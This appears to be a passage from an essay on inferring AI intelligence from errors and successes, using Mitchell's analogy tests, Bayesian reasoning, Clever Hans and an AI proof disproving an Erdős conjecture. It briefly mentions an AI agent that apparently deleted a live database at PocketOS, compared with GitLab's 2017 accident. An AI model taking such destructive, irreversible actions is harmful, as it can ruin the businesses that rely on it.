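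Mitchell's own work led to a similar dispute. She and Martha Lewis gave people and GPT models puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?", but with the alphabet in a new order. Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* reports that people did about as well as with the normal alphabet, while the models did much worse. Other researchers replied that the new version required counting along the alphabet, which those models did badly without a program to help them. If so, the models' failure doesn't show that they couldn't make analogies, though trouble counting along a list of 26 letters is also a surprising weakness.

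Millière and Rathkopf also reject what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a method can't be general if it differs from the human one. A network with a general method for adding can add, even if no person would use that method, whereas a network with a huge table of memorised sums can't, because it fails on sums outside the table. So a system isn't shown to lack intelligence just because it works differently from us. Mitchell's point about the kiwis still stands, though, because a method that fails when someone mentions the size of the fruit isn't very general.

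*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks whether we should excuse slips in people while counting them against models. An accident at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, is a good test. On 31 January 2017, an engineer there was trying to repair a copy of the company's database that had fallen behind the live one. The engineer meant to clear the data folder on the copy's server but ran the command on the live server, and stopped it within a second or two, after it had deleted about 300 gigabytes of data. Several of the company's backup systems turned out not to work, and it had to restore a snapshot about six hours old.

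Something very similar probably happened at PocketOS. Nobody thought the GitLab engineer lacked intelligence or didn't know what deletion does. We had far more evidence about the engineer, so judging the two cases differently may not be a double standard.

### How much should one error count?

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh an error against everything else we know:

odds after the error = odds before × P(error | ability missing) / P(error | ability present)

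Here, "odds" means the odds that the system lacks the ability. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the error is if the system lacks the ability than if it has it.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose we think it equally likely that an agent can or can't tell a live database from a test copy. An agent that can tell them apart deletes the wrong one in 1 out of 1,000 sessions, and an agent that can't does so in 20 out of 1,000. The likelihood ratio is 20, so after one wrong deletion the odds are 20 to 1 that the agent lacks the ability.

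But a session without an accident is evidence too. Each such session multiplies the odds that the agent lacks the ability by 0.980/0.999, or about 0.981. After one accident and 300 uneventful sessions, those odds are 20 × 0.981³⁰⁰, or about 0.06, which is roughly 16 to 1 that the agent has the ability. Someone who reads only about the accident would put the odds at 20 to 1 that the agent lacks it, and would probably be wrong.

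The same calculation explains why we excuse the engineer. If years of good work had put the odds that the engineer couldn't tell the servers apart at 1 to 10,000, one accident would raise them only to 1 to 500.

A strange error could also come from a system that reasons well but not as people do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1 per cent of people would subtract the five small kiwis, as would 10 per cent of systems that reason well in some other way and 40 per cent of systems that only match patterns. The error then favours pattern matching over human-like reasoning by a factor of 40, but over a different kind of good reasoning by a factor of only 4.

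Mitchell's argument gains its strength from repeated errors. Five errors like this on unrelated tasks would favour pattern matching by 4⁵, or about 1,000 to 1, if the errors were independent and we ignored the model's successes. But nobody knows the real numbers. We know roughly what mistakes competent people make because we have met many such people, but we know much less about what mistakes a competent system that reasons differently would make.

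### Testing successes the same way

Successes can mislead us as easily as errors. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, tapped out answers so well that an official German study in 1904 declared his abilities genuine. But correct answers were about as likely if he was reading the questioner's face as if he was adding, so more answers of the same kind could not show which he was doing.

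The psychologist Oskar Pfungst settled the question by finding conditions in which the two explanations predicted different results. Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face or when the questioner didn't know the answer. His mistakes did show that an ability was missing, because a horse that could add would have kept answering correctly.

Mitchell wants more experiments of this kind on AI. Her group gave o3 and two other reasoning models simple puzzles with coloured grids, like those in Chollet's ARC, and asked them to state the rule as well as draw the answer. When their grids were right, the models stated the intended rule about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for people. Some of the models' correct grids may therefore have come from shortcuts, though the evidence isn't conclusive, because a model's stated rule may not be the one it used. *Severe testing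 of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes a similar criticism by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, who argue that when a network recognises objects as well as people do, this is very weak evidence that it recognises them in the same way.

A mathematical discovery is harder to explain away. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 100 points, spaced one unit apart, has 180 such pairs. Other arrangements do better, but Erdős conjectured that the number can't grow much faster than n. More exactly, for any ε above zero, it should stay below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved him wrong, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*

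The model can't have remembered this answer, because nobody had found it. It also can't have reached it by favouring familiar statements, because the familiar statement was Erdős's conjecture. Pure chance can't explain it either. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every token at random. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of writing a particular proof of 1,000 tokens would be 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰. A system can fail in many ways at a task it is able to do, but it can almost never prove a theorem by accident, so one verified proof is much better evidence of an ability than one error is of its absence.

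A more serious alternative is that the model found the proof through a large search and some luck. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, who interviewed Mitchell for Quanta Magazine, explained that the proof connects two parts of mathematics in a way that hadn't really been tried before. Mitchell calls this creative, but it reminds her of EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat wrote decades ago. As she remembers it, the program combined hundreds of mathematical ideas, and a person had to pick out the few interesting results. She wants to know how much reasoning the OpenAI model produced, how many wrong paths it followed and how it recognised the right one.

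Her last question matters most. If the model worked out for itself which path led to a proof, it did the part that EURISKO left to people. If researchers picked out one good result from among thousands of bad ones, they deserve some of the credit. Even then, the model had to produce a long argument in which every step was correct.

If "prediction" means continuing text in the most familiar way, it explains the proof badly. If it means predicting what an excellent mathematician would write, the model had to work out the proof to make the prediction, because no mathematician had written it. A follower of Block or Searle could still say that the process behind the proof wasn't real thought, but they couldn't plausibly deny that the system has an ability we take as a sign of high intelligence in people.

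The proof doesn't show that the same model would count the kiwis correctly. Mitchell's point about jaggedness also applies to successes, so we should be as careful about inferring general intelligence from one proof as about inferring a lack of intelligence from one error.

### Reliability is a different thing

The program that Lawsen asked for prints all 32,767 moves for 15 discs, and if it is correct, it will do so every time. It is far more reliable than the models that wrote it, but nobody would call it intelligent. Similarly, good mathematicians often make arithmetic mistakes that a calculator would hardly ever make.

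Reliability matters more than intelligence when we decide what to let a system do, and how reliable it must be depends on how much harm a failure would do. A model that fails to prove a theorem 999 times and succeeds once is still very useful, because people or a proof-checking program can throw away the failures. An agent that handles a live database correctly 999 times and deletes it once may ruin a company. The same model could do both jobs, and it would be just as intelligent when it deleted the database as when it found the proof.

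After its accident, GitLab worked on its backups and on making it clearer which server a command would run on, rather than looking for more intelligent engineers. Both measures would also help with an agent, whether or not it is intelligent.
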